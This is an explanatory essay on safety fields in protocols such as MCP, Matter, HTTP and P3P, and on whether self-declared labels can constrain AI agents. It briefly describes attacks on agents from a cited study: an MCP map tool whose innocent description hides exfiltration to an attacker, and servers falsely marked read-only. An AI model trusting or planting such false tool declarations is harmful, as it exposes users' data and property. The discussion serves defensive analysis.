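# Safety information in machine-to-machine protocols as a way to constrain AI agents

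## How machine protocols describe what a device or tool will do

A machine-to-machine protocol is an agreed format in which one program or device sends requests and reports to another. Locks and thermostats from rival makers use Matter, factory machines use OPC UA, and many robots use the message formats of ROS, the Robot Operating System. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI applications use to find and call outside tools. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, and it acts on the world by sending messages in formats like these.

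Some of those formats include *safety fields*, which are defined places in a message or device description for information about danger, reversibility, permitted limits or safe state. Engineers wrote safety fields long before language models could operate devices or tools. Several groups now want richer fields, so that an agent has the relevant facts before it acts. Skeptics answer that a label can't stop an agent from acting, and that only limits built into the device, server or network protect people. Both positions depend on what happens between a model's decision and its effect.

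### From decision to effect

A language model produces text, and the *host*, the application that runs the model, looks for tool requests in that text. The host turns each request into a protocol message and sends it to a *server*, which in MCP means the program that offers the tools. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's security, describes the host as the checkpoint. The model never reaches a data source directly, so the host can hold a request to delete a file until a user or a policy approves it. The server does the work and returns a result, which the host adds to the model's working text. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop that ends when the model gives its final answer or when something like a time limit stops it.

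A host finds and uses a server's tools mainly through two messages. It sends `tools/list` to request the available tools, and the reply gives each tool's name, a plain-language description, the inputs it accepts and, optionally, annotations about its behavior. It sends `tools/call` to run one tool, giving the tool's name and inputs. The current specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model may find and use them on its own, but it also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

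### One request to unlock a door

Home Assistant, an open-source program for running a smart home, can act as an MCP server for Claude or ChatGPT. If a user asks Claude to let the plumber in, a command passes from the model through the host and Home Assistant to the lock, whose motor draws back the bolt.

Home Assistant's *Built-in intents* lists no "unlock" command; `HassTurnOff` is used to unlock doors instead. It accepts a name, area, floor, domain (such as lock or light) and device class, all optional, but has no input for risk, reason or duration. In a 2025 copy of Home Assistant's source code, the command's description is "Turns off/closes a device or entity", but according to a comment further down, "on" means lock and "off" means unlock when the device is a lock. Later versions may word it differently, but a model relying on that description alone could reasonably infer that the command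 would leave the door shut.

If the lock uses Matter, Home Assistant next sends it a command named `UnlockDoor`. In Matter.js, an open-source implementation that reproduces the specification's text, this command has a single field, an optional PIN code. The lock's description of itself is much fuller. It covers the type of lock, whether remote commands currently work, how many seconds pass before the lock automatically relocks, and the state of the bolt, including "not fully locked" and an empty value for when the hardware can't determine the state, for instance after a power cut. A lock with a door sensor can also report the door as ajar, jammed or forced open. The description doesn't cover what is behind the door, who is standing in front of it, or whether anyone can undo the consequences of unlocking it, such as a theft, which relocking the door would not reverse.

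Whether an action is dangerous depends on the circumstances, so this is not simply an oversight. Home Assistant's *Unlock lock* suggests using the action to "remove one step from an emergency exit path", because a locked door is dangerous when the house is full of smoke. A manufacturer filling in a yes-or-no field for "dangerous" could not give an answer that was right both then and under ordinary conditions. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol make the same point about software on their blog, where they write that the safety of a tool that searches email depends on which other tools the agent has.

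### Four kinds of safety field

People use "safety information" for at least four different things, and an argument that works for one often fails for another.

A protocol field can describe an action before anyone takes it. For example, MCP's optional `destructiveHint` is a true-or-false value for whether a tool's changes destroy something. A host can read it and ask the user before running the tool. Matter's unlock command has no equivalent field.

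Reports of present state are much more common in machinery. The OPC Foundation specifies that the variable `EmergencyStop` in OPC UA's standard description of a robot is true whenever at least one of the robot's emergency stop functions is active. An agent that reads "false" can conclude that no emergency stop is active, but not that the robot can move safely. The OPC Foundation's *7.7 SafetyStateType ObjectType Definition* restricts all the safety state data to "informational purpose only" and rules out its use in functional safety, the engineering discipline of making control systems fail without hurting people.

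A permitted range is the set of values a device accepts or tolerates. For example, Home Assistant's command for moving a blind or valve takes a position from 0 to 100. In June 2026, Matter gained a standard way for devices to communicate their operational limits, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*. A range helps an agent plan because the agent can check a value against the limits before sending a command.

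The last kind is a message that the receiver in a protected safety connection must receive on time. If these messages stop or arrive damaged, the receiver must go to a safe state. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *OPC UA Safety Specification* describes such a scheme for factory controllers. It uses the black channel approach, in which the two ends treat everything between them as unreliable and detect errors themselves. The international version, IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025), is for "safety devices only", which excludes a laptop running a language model.

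### Hints, enforced limits and who vouches for them

A *hint* is a safety field that the reader may use or ignore. An *enforced limit* is a restriction that the device, server or network applies whatever the agent decides. The door lock's report that its bolt is open is a hint, while its PIN rule is an enforced limit. If the owner requires a PIN for remote commands, the lock must not grant access without one, and repeated wrong codes block every attempt for up to 255 seconds. The lock also has a mode in which it answers remote lock and unlock commands with "failure" and does nothing. Matter devices also keep a list of access grants. According to Matter.js, the device itself uses this list to decide whether the sender has the privilege to interact with it.

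Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* states that a robot arm stops and loses drive power if it exceeds a safety limit or its safety system detects a fault. The company puts each safety function's rate of dangerous failure below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or roughly one in 5.6 million hours. No comparable figure exists for how likely a language model is to take a hint into account.

Some arrangements fall between the two, with software turning a hint into a limit. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* page describes a read-only switch that leaves an AI application only the tools marked as changing nothing. This restriction works only if the tools are marked correctly. The switch is also off by default, and the standard setup, which requires an administrator account, offers tools that can perform any action in the house. The remaining safeguard is an *approval step*, where a person must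 agree before a call goes ahead. Claude, for example, asks permission for each tool unless the user has chosen to always allow it.

Enforcing safety requirements can disable useful functions, as Google's smart-home platform illustrates. Google's *Secondary User Verification* requires manufacturers to include a PIN challenge for unlocking doors, opening garages and disarming alarms before Google will certify their integrations. Nuki, a maker of smart locks, tells customers that voice commands for its locks currently do not work in Google Home, and attributes this to the switch to the Gemini model together with the PIN requirement. By Nuki's account, users can no longer lock doors by voice either, although locking is the safer action. Still, this is the right way for the system to fail, because a new model that could not meet the PIN requirement was unable to operate the lock.

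Google's rule also introduces a separate distinction, between self-declared and certified fields. The vendor fills in a *self-declared* field, such as MCP's annotations, with no outside check. For a *certified* field, a test laboratory or an assessor has compared the value with a standard before sale. Certification suits behavior that a tester can trigger. For example, a laboratory can switch on the PIN requirement, send `UnlockDoor` without a code and check whether the bolt moves. But it cannot test whether unlocking the door will be wise on a given evening, so the fields that would most help an agent's judgment tend to be ones that nobody can certify.

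A *cautious default* is the rule that a reader treats a missing field as the dangerous value. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a host should presume that a tool without annotations can change things, can destroy them, reaches outside systems and is not *idempotent*, which means that repeating a call with the same inputs may have a further effect. The burden of a missing annotation therefore falls on the vendor, whose tool triggers more warnings. The rule only works if hosts apply it, and the MCP maintainers concede that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

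### How a field gets into a standard

Different organizations write the standards for communication between machines. Companies that sell household devices write Matter through an industry alliance. The OPC Foundation, another industry group, developed its safety protocol with PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, and the IEC, which sets international electrical standards, published it. ISO covers robots and machinery, the engineers' association IEEE has a family of standards for medical devices, and the W3C and the IETF set standards for the web and the internet. MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a project of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

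New fields enter each protocol in a similar way. Someone proposes a field, a committee or group of maintainers debates it, and a board or editor accepts a new version. In MCP, for example, proposal 2567 removed protocol-level sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). When five proposals for new MCP annotations were open at once, the maintainers suggested asking what each would make a client do differently. Developers can also try out a field privately under a name they choose, but ordinary clients will ignore it because they have no code for it. Matter has scheduled releases about twice a year, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's handbook. The Alliance's board approves the documents, including the *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025), which it approved in July 2025. The board includes companies that sell products, such as the home-security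 firm ADT and the chipmaker Telink, both of which joined in June 2026 (Connectivity Standards Alliance, 2026).

A field accepted into a standard can still be optional. The OPC Foundation's first robot specification made the overall emergency-stop value mandatory but the list of individual stop functions optional. Matter's PIN requirement exists only on locks that can check a code sent over the network, so a lock without that feature can conform without having the rule. In MCP, servers "must" validate their inputs, but a human "should" be able to deny a call, and in standards language "should" leaves room for exceptions. Conformance tests can hold a product only to what the text requires. Even a mandatory field reaches homes slowly, since manufacturers adopt each Matter release on their own timelines.

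### Why use protocols at all, and the first doubt

A safety field in a shared protocol has to be defined only once, and then any vendor can fill it in and any agent can read it. Without a shared protocol, every model needs a separate connector for every tool, so ten models and a thousand tools need ten thousand connectors, a problem Gaire and colleagues credit MCP with removing. One directory alone listed more than 6,000 MCP servers when Bühler and colleagues wrote. Devices also outlast models. Matter has covered locks since its first release in November 2022, and a lock from that year may by now have been controlled by several generations of AI models. A rule in the lock applies to every model that controls it, whereas retraining one model doesn't change its successors or competitors.

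But a field constrains only software that heeds it, and even well-intentioned developers can misread one. In Matter's list of a lock's supported modes, a bit set to one means that the mode is *not* supported, which reverses the usual convention, so the specification includes a warning. Deliberately false declarations are a worse problem. An MCP server can declare itself read-only and still delete the user's files. Bühler and colleagues reproduce a published attack in which a map tool with an innocent description secretly sends its requests to an attacker's address. They argue that MCP defines messages and roles but leaves enforcement to the host, while many servers run with all the privileges of the agent's own process.

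Their remedy keeps the declaration and enforces it. Each server gets a manifest of the files, networks and secrets it needs, and a separate program blocks everything else, adding an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. The team generated manifests automatically and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers; those who replied judged 80.9% correct as written. This is good evidence that declared limits can be enforced with little overhead. As the team acknowledges, enforcement does not prevent harmful acts that the permissions allow. For example, an agent with the right to unlock the door can unlock it for the wrong person.

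Matter now lets a controller send a thermostat a time-limited suggestion instead of a command. The thermostat decides whether to follow it based on the user's preferences and recent manual changes, and returns a standard explanation if it declines. Leaving the decision to the device rather than the agent suits a thermostat, which has a temperature sensor and a record of its owner's settings, but a lock has far less information on which to base a decision.

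Whether a safety field can restrain an agent therefore depends on who fills it in, who checks it, what the reader must do when it is missing, and what happens to the people who relied on it and to whoever filled it in if it is false. A sensor fills in the position of a bolt, for example, while a tool's author fills in the tool's annotations. A laboratory may check the field before sale, the device may check it at every command, or nobody may check it.

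## Web requests marked as safe, and the software that trusted them

The web has had a safety field since the 1990s, and in May 2005 people lost data because a program relied on it. The field is the *method*, a word such as `GET` or `DELETE` in every request under HTTP, the protocol browsers use to communicate with websites. HTTP's designers classed some methods as safe so that programs could send them without human supervision.

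### What "safe" and "idempotent" mean in HTTP

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard (RFC 9110), defines a request method as safe if it is "essentially read-only", meaning that a request using it is neither meant nor expected to change anything on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method also shouldn't cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden. The purpose is to let automated software run without risk of causing harm, specifically spiders, which crawl the web to build search indexes, and prefetchers, which load pages before a user asks for them.

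Some methods are also idempotent, so repeating a request is meant to have no further effect. When a connection drops before the reply arrives, the sender can't tell whether the server acted. If the method is idempotent, the sender can send the request again.

An online address book illustrates the four main methods:

| Method | Example | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET` | Show Ana's entry | Yes | Yes |
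| `PUT` | Replace Ana's entry with this version | No | Yes |
| `DELETE` | Remove Ana's entry | No | Yes |
| `POST` | Add a new entry for Ana | No | No |

Sending the `POST` request twice may create two entries for Ana. Sending `DELETE` twice may produce an error the second time, but the entry is gone either way. An idempotent action can therefore be as destructive as any other, and the label only means that repeating it won't do further damage.

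Even that assurance covers only single requests. The HTTP standard in force in 2005, Fielding and colleagues' *Hypertext Transfer Protocol* (1999, RFC 2616), warned that a sequence of idempotent requests may not itself be idempotent. Suppose a program reads an account balance with `GET` and then uses `PUT` to set it ten dollars higher. Repeating either request alone has no further effect, but repeating the pair adds another ten dollars.

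Under both versions of the standard, a server may still do something harmful when it receives a `GET` request, even though the request is defined as safe. The user can't be held accountable for the harm because they didn't ask for it. The 2022 text gives the example of clicking on an advertisement, a safe request that often charges the advertiser. The label is therefore more about who is to blame than what will happen. Roy Fielding, who co-wrote both versions, made this point in 1996 to a developer who routinely built applications that broke the rule. He said that doing so meant taking "personal responsibility for any loss of property" that followed, including loss caused by "normal automated processes".

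### How deleting became "safe"

Few developers mislabeled requests on purpose. An ordinary link on a web page always sends `GET`. To send `POST`, a developer needed a script or a form with a button, and many designers found buttons ugly or hard to fit into a page. So they made "delete" a link, which marked deleting as safe. Some didn't know that using a link had this meaning. One web application developer, commenting on the 2005 episode, had never come across the advice on `GET` and `POST`, or the word "idempotent".

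This is the reverse of a cautious default. A developer who gave the matter no thought ended up with the label "safe".

By 1999 the standard's wording also allowed exceptions for good reason. It said `GET` "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, whereas the HTTP/1.0 text reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods* said "should never". Many developers thought they had a good reason, because their delete links appeared only after a user had logged in. *google web accelerator vs rails* (2005) points out that the rest of the web's automated software never exposed the flaw, because spiders don't log in.

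### The Google Web Accelerator

On May 4, 2005, Google released a test version of the Web Accelerator, a free program that sped up browsing partly by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on the links. It ran alongside the user's browser, so it had access to whatever the user had logged in to.

In the same week, 37signals, a small software company in Chicago, launched Backpack, an application for organizing personal information. Some users soon reported that their pages were disappearing. The company's president, Jason Fried, explained in *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) that the accelerator was in effect clicking every link on the page, including "delete this". Backpack's developers had no obvious reason to expect this, since until then only a person could reach those links.

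An approval step works only if the request has to pass through it. On many sites, the step was a box asking "Are you sure you want to delete this?", which a script displayed in the browser when someone clicked the link. The accelerator requested the link's address directly without running the script, and the server deleted the page without checking whether anyone had agreed.

Fried said in Hicks (2005), *Google's Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, that 37signals began blocking the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. The accelerator marked its advance requests as "prefetch" in a header, a short labeled line, so a server could recognize and refuse them.

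The damage seems to have been limited. Fried said a few users had complained about deleted accounts. A reader of the 37signals post reported losing important sales leads from a company database, and a British programmer told Hicks that the accelerator kept signing him out of his email, apparently by following the "sign out" link. Other readers installed the accelerator, opened pages full of delete links and lost nothing.

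Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer web products, described to Hicks a rule that may be part of the explanation. The accelerator skipped links containing a question mark, on the assumption that links that performed functions like deletion usually had one. That was true of older sites, with addresses like `index.php?action=delete&id=2`, but newer applications favored tidier addresses like `/delete/2/`, which the rule would miss. A reader who had failed to reproduce the deletions suggested the rule as the reason, and it fits that reader's tests, although another reader reported that the accelerator also fetched some links with question marks.

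Google guessed that links containing a question mark might be dangerous to prefetch, although the question mark had never been a safety field. Mayer conceded that the guess might be wrong. Mozilla's browser also skipped such links when prefetching, but its developers, whom Willison quotes in *Mozilla prefetching*, said this was because browsers could seldom reuse those pages from their stored copies.

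A second label, the cache-control header, failed in the same week. Websites use it to mark which pages are meant for one person only. Google relied on these headers to decide which pages to store on its own servers, and it showed people pages bearing other users' names on as many as five sites. Mayer attributed this to how the sites had set their headers, and said that nobody had been able to act as another user.

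### Who was at fault

David Heinemeier Hansson, the 37signals programmer who created the Ruby on Rails web framework, argued that Google had ignored how people built websites. He said that "SHOULD NOT" was a recommendation and that a login page had always kept automated software out. In *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, he compared the program to a faulty car. Bicking added in *Breaking the Web We Have* that the standards bodies had never given developers a link that sent `POST`. He also pointed to Mozilla's alternative, which, with a few exceptions, prefetched only links that a page's author had marked for prefetching.

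Mark Nottingham, who later co-edited the 2022 standard, replied under the 37signals post that `GET` without side effects was "the way the Web is designed". Caches and spiders depended on it. Several of Heinemeier Hansson's readers agreed, and two of them recalled that ordinary spiders had already undone people's edits in Instiki, his earlier wiki software, by following its "revert" links.

The best argument against the sites was that their delete links were dangerous even before Google's accelerator existed. If a website changes data in response to `GET`, any other page can trigger the change by embedding the address, and the visitor's browser will send the request with the visitor's login attached. A reader of the 37signals post gave a harmless example, a single line of code that would switch a visitor's Google settings to Pig Latin. The developer Simon Willison at first defended the sites'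 reading of "SHOULD NOT", but changed his mind because of this risk.

Still, Google could have prevented the losses much more easily than the sites could. It had one program to change, while there were thousands of sites, many with no active maintainer. Google also had evidence that sites used plain links for deletion, because its own Blogger service used them for deleting comments, although the accelerator's rule would have skipped those links because they contained a question mark. Techdirt argued in *Google Plays The Blame Game On Accelerator* (2005) that a company should never base a product on everyone else acting perfectly. The benefit of prefetching was also modest. In *Prefetching (again)*, Nottingham (2005) recalled that after years of research and commercial trials, specialists had concluded that it wasn't worth the overhead for conventional web caches.

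The sites broke the standard, and Google was careless to trust them. The people who lost their pages had made neither mistake, and a rule about who is accountable did not restore their pages.

Some cases don't fit the division between safe and unsafe requests. Bicking later gave the example of opening an email, which ought to be an ordinary link but also marks the message as read. A prefetcher that opened every message in advance would delete nothing, but the user could no longer tell which messages were new.

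### What changed afterwards

Google stopped offering the accelerator for download within days. MediaPost's *Google Puts Brakes on Accelerator* (2005) reported that Google cited capacity as the reason. When the program returned in October, users found that it no longer attached the "prefetch" header, so the block that 37signals and others had used stopped working. In *Google at it again*, Bicking (2005) was furious but conceded that skipping links with question marks might be enough.

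Developers kept breaking the rule. Nordstrom (2009), writing to the group that maintains HTTP, remarked that `GET` requests should have no side effects "but often have anyway". But the standard did become stricter. Fielding and colleagues give the example of the address `page?do=delete` and require the site's owner to disable the action when a request uses a safe method. A site that complies turns a hint into an enforced limit, because its server will not delete anything in response to `GET`, whether a person or a program sent the request.

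A search with long or complicated inputs doesn't fit well into a web address, so developers often sent it by `POST`. Other software then had to treat the search as potentially unsafe, even though it was harmless. The IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) defines a new method for such requests that is explicitly safe and idempotent.

Automated software no longer uses only safe methods. According to http.dev's *HTTP Methods*, Google's crawlers now send `POST` and occasionally `PUT` and `DELETE`, the last two from scripts that run when the crawler loads a page. A developer who moves a delete action from `GET` to `POST` has labeled it correctly, but can't assume that only people will trigger it.

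### The same two words on physical devices

HTTP attaches safety to the method, so everything a site does through `POST` gets the same label. Engineers looked for ways to label individual operations instead. In a 2002 message, Masinter recalled a proposal for a "Safe" header that would let a server report that a request had been safe. Most of the uses the HTTP group considered needed this information only after the request. But a prefetcher needs it beforehand, and so does an agent deciding whether to act. W3C's *Safe interactions* notes that by 2004 a draft of WSDL 2.0, a language for describing web services, had a "safety" property for each operation.

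The W3C then applied the idea to devices. W3C's *Web of Things (WoT) Thing Description 1.1* specifies a file that describes a device to other software. The file lists properties to read or set, actions to invoke and events that the device may report. Actions typically stand for physical processes that take time, and each can have two optional true-or-false fields:

- `safe` is true if invoking the action changes no internal state.
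- `idempotent` is true if software can call the action repeatedly with the same input and get the same result.

Both default to false if the vendor omits them, so a vendor who gives them no thought gets the cautious value. This corrects the weakness that caused problems for the web developers.

WebThings, an open-source platform for connected devices, publishes a sample description of a lamp with a "fade" action. The action takes a brightness from 0 to 100 percent and a duration in milliseconds, and the sample includes neither field. With both filled in, the entry could read:

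```json
"fade": {
  "description": "Fade the lamp to a given level",
  "safe": false,
  "idempotent": true
}
```

Fading changes the lamp's brightness, so it isn't safe in this sense. Fading to 30 percent twice leaves the lamp at 30 percent, so it is idempotent. Without the fields, a careful program would have to assume that repeating the request might have a further effect, so it would not resend the command after a dropped connection, though this hardly matters for a lamp.

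The word "safe" is a bigger problem because it has two meanings that can conflict. The same sample uses the everyday meaning in its "overheated" event, which is for when the lamp exceeds its safe operating temperature. In the `safe` field, the word means only that an action changes no state. The manufacturer of an X-ray gauge that measures the thickness of a steel sheet could truthfully mark taking a measurement as `safe: true`, because it changes no setting, even though it would irradiate anyone standing in the beam. An emergency stop changes the state of the whole machine, so the correct value is `safe: false`. A program that asked for a person's approval before every action marked `safe: false` would also ask before an emergency stop.

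The Model Context Protocol's `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint` are later versions of HTTP's "safe" and "idempotent" labels. "Read-only" is a better name than "safe" because it is harder to mistake for a promise that no harm will result.

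## P3P: privacy codes that websites filled in themselves

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was a 2002 W3C standard for publishing a website's privacy policy in codes that software could read. Websites that misused it got Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, to accept cookies that it would otherwise have blocked. That was more valuable than the tidier page developers got by putting "delete" behind an ordinary link. P3P dealt with privacy rather than physical danger, and a false code injured nobody. But the same incentives apply to any self-declared safety field, because software treats some values better than others and nobody checks the value the vendor chooses.

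### How the browser judged a cookie

A cookie is a small piece of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser and receives back on later visits. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the one running the site, typically an advertising network, which can use it to recognize the same browser across many sites.

*Necessary But Not Sufficient* (Cranor 2012) cites an estimate that reading the privacy policy of every site a person visits would take 244 hours a year, with each policy read once. P3P's designers wanted browsers to do this reading. A site could describe its privacy practices in two forms. The full policy was a file in which the site chose from 17 categories of data, 12 purposes, six kinds of recipient and five rules on how long to keep the data. The *compact policy* was a string of three- and four-character codes that the site sent along with a cookie. The standard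 required any site with a compact policy to publish a full one too, and to make its statements in good faith.

Microsoft built the compact policy into Internet Explorer 6, released in August 2001, before the standard was final. By default, the browser blocked third-party cookies that had no compact policy or an "unsatisfactory" one. Microsoft (2001) applied that word to cookies tied to personally identifiable information that the site put to secondary uses without letting people opt in or out.

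Suppose an advertising network sends this line with its cookie:

```
P3P: CP="CAO IVA SAM IND ONL"
```

The codes mean that the network lets people see their contact details and some other data (CAO), analyzes information about individuals (IVA), shares it with companies that have similar privacy policies (SAM), may keep it indefinitely (IND) and holds email addresses or similar contact details (ONL). Internet Explorer blocks the cookie. Lyon (2001) explained the rule behind such decisions to a developer on a W3C mailing list. If a policy includes ONL, IVA and SAM each need an added "i" for opt-in or "o" for opt-out.

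| String sent | Meaning | Third-party cookie |
|---|---|---|
| None | No statement | Blocked |
| `CAO IVA SAM IND ONL` | Uses and shares contact details | Blocked |
| `CAO IVAo SAMo IND ONL` | The same, but people can opt out | Accepted |
| `HONK` | None, since the standard has no such code | Accepted |

Facebook sent `HONK` in 2009, and Internet Explorer accepted it because the browser only searched the string for forbidden combinations. Under the standard, browsers were to treat an unknown code as absent, so that new codes could be added later. But an absent code meant that the site did not engage in the practice. Internet Explorer's default was therefore cautious when the whole string was missing but permissive when a code was missing.

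The rule did put pressure on companies. BetaNews' *IE6 Privacy Features Cause Advertising Headache* described internal AOL documents about banner ads that the new browser was turning into error pages, and suggested that some companies might have to change their privacy practices, as P3P's supporters had hoped. According to Cranor, Microsoft's decision led advertising networks to adopt P3P widely, and about a third of the most popular websites did so too. But a dishonest network could add the letter "o" to its code to declare that people could opt out, without building the opt-out that an honest network had to provide.

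### What the 2010 study found

In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) checked how sites used the codes. They assembled 55,636 web addresses, mostly from the stored results of a privacy search engine, and added the 100 most-visited sites, sites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe, and 75 advertising networks. In August 2010 their crawler collected compact policies from 33,139 sites.

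Comparing every string with what the site did would have taken too long, so the team wrote scripts to find strings that could not be right. The scripts checked for codes that don't exist, required kinds of code that were missing, and contradictions, such as a site that says it telemarkets but collects no phone numbers. They found at least one error on 11,176 sites, or 34%. Missing codes were the most common problem, affecting 19% of sites. Of the 48 most-visited sites with compact policies, 21 had errors. Only 21% of all the sites published the full policy the standard required.

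The 34% figure overstates the share of organizations that made mistakes. Six domains, led by the free web host Tripod, accounted for about 40% of the faulty strings, and the share with errors fell to 24% when the team counted each domain once. But 34% is too low as a measure of false statements, because a well-formed string can still be untrue.

The most common such string came from a 2002 post on the technical publisher O'Reilly's blog, which recommended it as a way to make a cookie "survive any privacy setting". Leon and colleagues found it on 4,360 sites, 13% of the total, and their scripts detected no error in it. They then checked 30 of these sites by hand. They couldn't find a privacy policy for fifteen, five had policies that didn't mention cookies, and the other ten had policies inconsistent with the string. If the string was false everywhere it appeared, nearly half of the sites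 in the study had a faulty or false compact policy.

Another 2,756 sites sent `CAO PSA OUR`, which has no code for the kind of data or how long the site keeps it. The team traced this string to Microsoft's support website, which recommended it as a workaround. Internet Explorer sometimes treated a site's own content as third-party when it appeared inside a frame. Many developers who copied the string probably just wanted their login pages to work again.

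One popular question-and-answer site also published a sample string of codes, but directly beneath it warned that a site's codes "MUST truthfully represent" its own policy. The team did not find that string in its data. They attribute its absence to the warning, though one string is weak evidence for that.

### Companies that sent no policy at all

Some of the largest companies did not send plausible strings. Amazon sent `AMZN`. Facebook sent `HONK`, then two codes about resolving disputes, and later a sentence stating that it had no P3P policy, with a link to its reasons. Google's string began "This is not a P3P policy!" and included a link. People could understand these sentences, but browsers did not normally display them, and Internet Explorer accepted the cookies.

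In February 2012, Microsoft's *Google Bypassing User Privacy Settings* accused Google of getting around users' privacy choices. Microsoft conceded that Google was exploiting the standard's rule about unknown codes, but pointed out that the standard also banned false or misleading statements.

The companies gave different reasons for not fully complying with P3P. Facebook argued that P3P was out of date because the W3C had suspended work on it and most browsers did not fully support it. Amazon later adopted a valid-looking compact policy but declined to write a full one, citing the "binary limitations" of the required code. Writing for Google in *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, Whetstone said that obeying the rule was "impractical" for newer features such as Facebook's "Like" buttons and signing in to other sites with a Google account. She also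 noted that the 2010 study had found errors on Microsoft's own live.com and msn.com, and that Microsoft's support page had spread one of the faulty strings.

Google's argument about the features was reasonable, since a rule from 2001 could not distinguish a sign-in button from an advertising tracker. But the right response was to persuade Microsoft to change the rule, or to tell users that a button wouldn't work under their settings. Sending a string that a browser would process as "collects nothing" took the decision away from users without their knowledge. Microsoft's position was weak too, because the 2010 study had described the loophole well over a year before Microsoft complained about Google.

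### Why nobody stopped it

P3P had no enforcement of its own. A draft of the specification, quoted in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, said P3P had no "technical mechanism for making sure sites act according to their policies" and left enforcement to laws and industry programs.

As of June 2012, Cranor knew of no public enforcement action over P3P, even though regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding. The US Federal Trade Commission had already acted against companies with deceptive written policies, and Leon and colleagues thought its powers also covered deceptive P3P codes. The closest thing to an enforcement action came from Britain, where the privacy regulator asked Google for an explanation after Microsoft complained, according to Out-Law's *ICO 'enquires' about Google's system for serving third-party cookies*.

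Private lawsuits also had trouble. Amazon users sued the company in March 2011, and a court dismissed the case that December, largely because they had not alleged any harm. In June 2012, a judge let one claim from their revised complaint proceed.

TRUSTe's seal was not a reliable sign of accurate codes either. Of the certified sites that had compact policies, 34% had errors in them, about the same rate as other sites. A visitor who saw the seal could easily have assumed that someone had checked the codes, but TRUSTe acknowledged that its reviews did not cover P3P.

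Leon and colleagues suggested that Microsoft have Internet Explorer run the same checks as their scripts, but warned that sites might switch to errors that were harder to detect. Versions 10 and 11 had an option to reject any string with an undefined code, as Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) explains, but it was off by default. The option would have caught `HONK` and Google's sentence, but not the two widely copied strings, which consisted entirely of real codes.

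Microsoft put more effort into a feature called Tracking Protection, which stops the browser from sending anything to servers on a list. The browser enforces this limit, so it doesn't depend on trackers declaring their practices honestly, but somebody has to compile the list and keep it current.

P3P's working group closed in 2006 for lack of industry participation before finishing a revised version, Cranor, Dobbs and colleagues' *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (2006). The W3C formally retired that draft on August 30, 2018.

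### The reward for a false value

In a blog post, Cranor, who had spent a good part of seven years on the standard, described the problem as a dilemma. Companies won't adopt a voluntary field unless they benefit from it. But if they benefit from sending a particular value, they also have a reason to send it when it is false, so any reward for adoption makes enforcement necessary.

The same would happen with a field for declaring danger. If an agent runs "harmless" tools immediately but waits for a person's approval before running "destructive" ones, vendors will be tempted to mark their tools harmless to make them more pleasant to use. The possibility of physical harm reduces this temptation somewhat, because someone whose door a device wrongly opened will notice the burglary and can prove the loss in court, whereas a person tracked by a cookie may never find out. Some newer schemes also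 discourage mislabeling through signed declarations and penalties for false ones.

### Was the vocabulary just too hard?

There is good evidence for a rival explanation, that sites got the codes wrong because the codes were difficult. Cranor and other colleagues had earlier found syntax errors in 73% of 14,720 *full* policies. Internet Explorer ignored full policies when it decided whether to block a cookie, so those errors did not help sites get their cookies accepted. Many of the errors in the 2010 study also look accidental, such as writing `OPT` for `OTP` or using a code from an early draft of the standard. Commercial sites often declared a "historical" purpose that the designers had meant for government archives.

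Internet Explorer's default filter accepted 98% of the faulty strings, but this is very little evidence about whether the errors were deliberate. The filter was so weak that it would have accepted random letters, and it also accepted more than 99% of the strings without detectable errors.

The copied strings are better evidence, because people published and chose them for their effect on the browser. *P3P sucks* (2007), a developer's blog post, gave `NID DSP ALL COR` as roughly the minimum needed to unblock a cookie, and explained that this amounted to claiming that the site collected no personal data. Confusion about the vocabulary also can't explain the string `HONK`.

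The two explanations also work together. When a mistake gets a cookie blocked, the developer sees a broken page and tries another string, but when a mistake gets the cookie accepted, the developer sees nothing wrong. Errors in the site's favor therefore accumulate over the years, even if hardly anyone means to deceive.

The format could also penalize sites for accurate codes. A compact policy could not group its codes, so a site that shared anonymous preferences but not contact details would appear to share both. Cranor thought an accurate compact policy from Facebook would probably have led to blocking, partly because of this flaw and partly because Facebook offered no way to opt out of tracking. A better vocabulary would have fixed the grouping flaw but not the lack of an opt-out.

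Apple tried a much simpler form in December 2020, when it began requiring developers to fill in privacy labels for their apps in the App Store. The labels are meant for shoppers rather than browsers, but developers can still benefit from showing that their apps protect privacy better. In a laboratory study that Cranor describes, 89 people bought goods with their own credit cards, and a significant number paid extra at sites with better privacy ratings when they could see the ratings.

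*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) tested 1,759 iPhone apps against their privacy labels. About 22% declared that they collected no data. Of those, 80% contained at least one tracking library (ready-made code from a company that collects data on users), compared with 93% of the apps that declared that they collected data. The first time they ran, 69% contacted a known tracking domain, compared with 91% of the other group. Some of the no-data labels may have been technically correct, because not every such contact counts as "collecting" data under Apple's definition. Choosing an app with a no-data label therefore made tracking somewhat less likely, but most of these apps still contacted a tracking company as soon as they were opened.

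## OPC UA Safety: certified safety messages between factory machines

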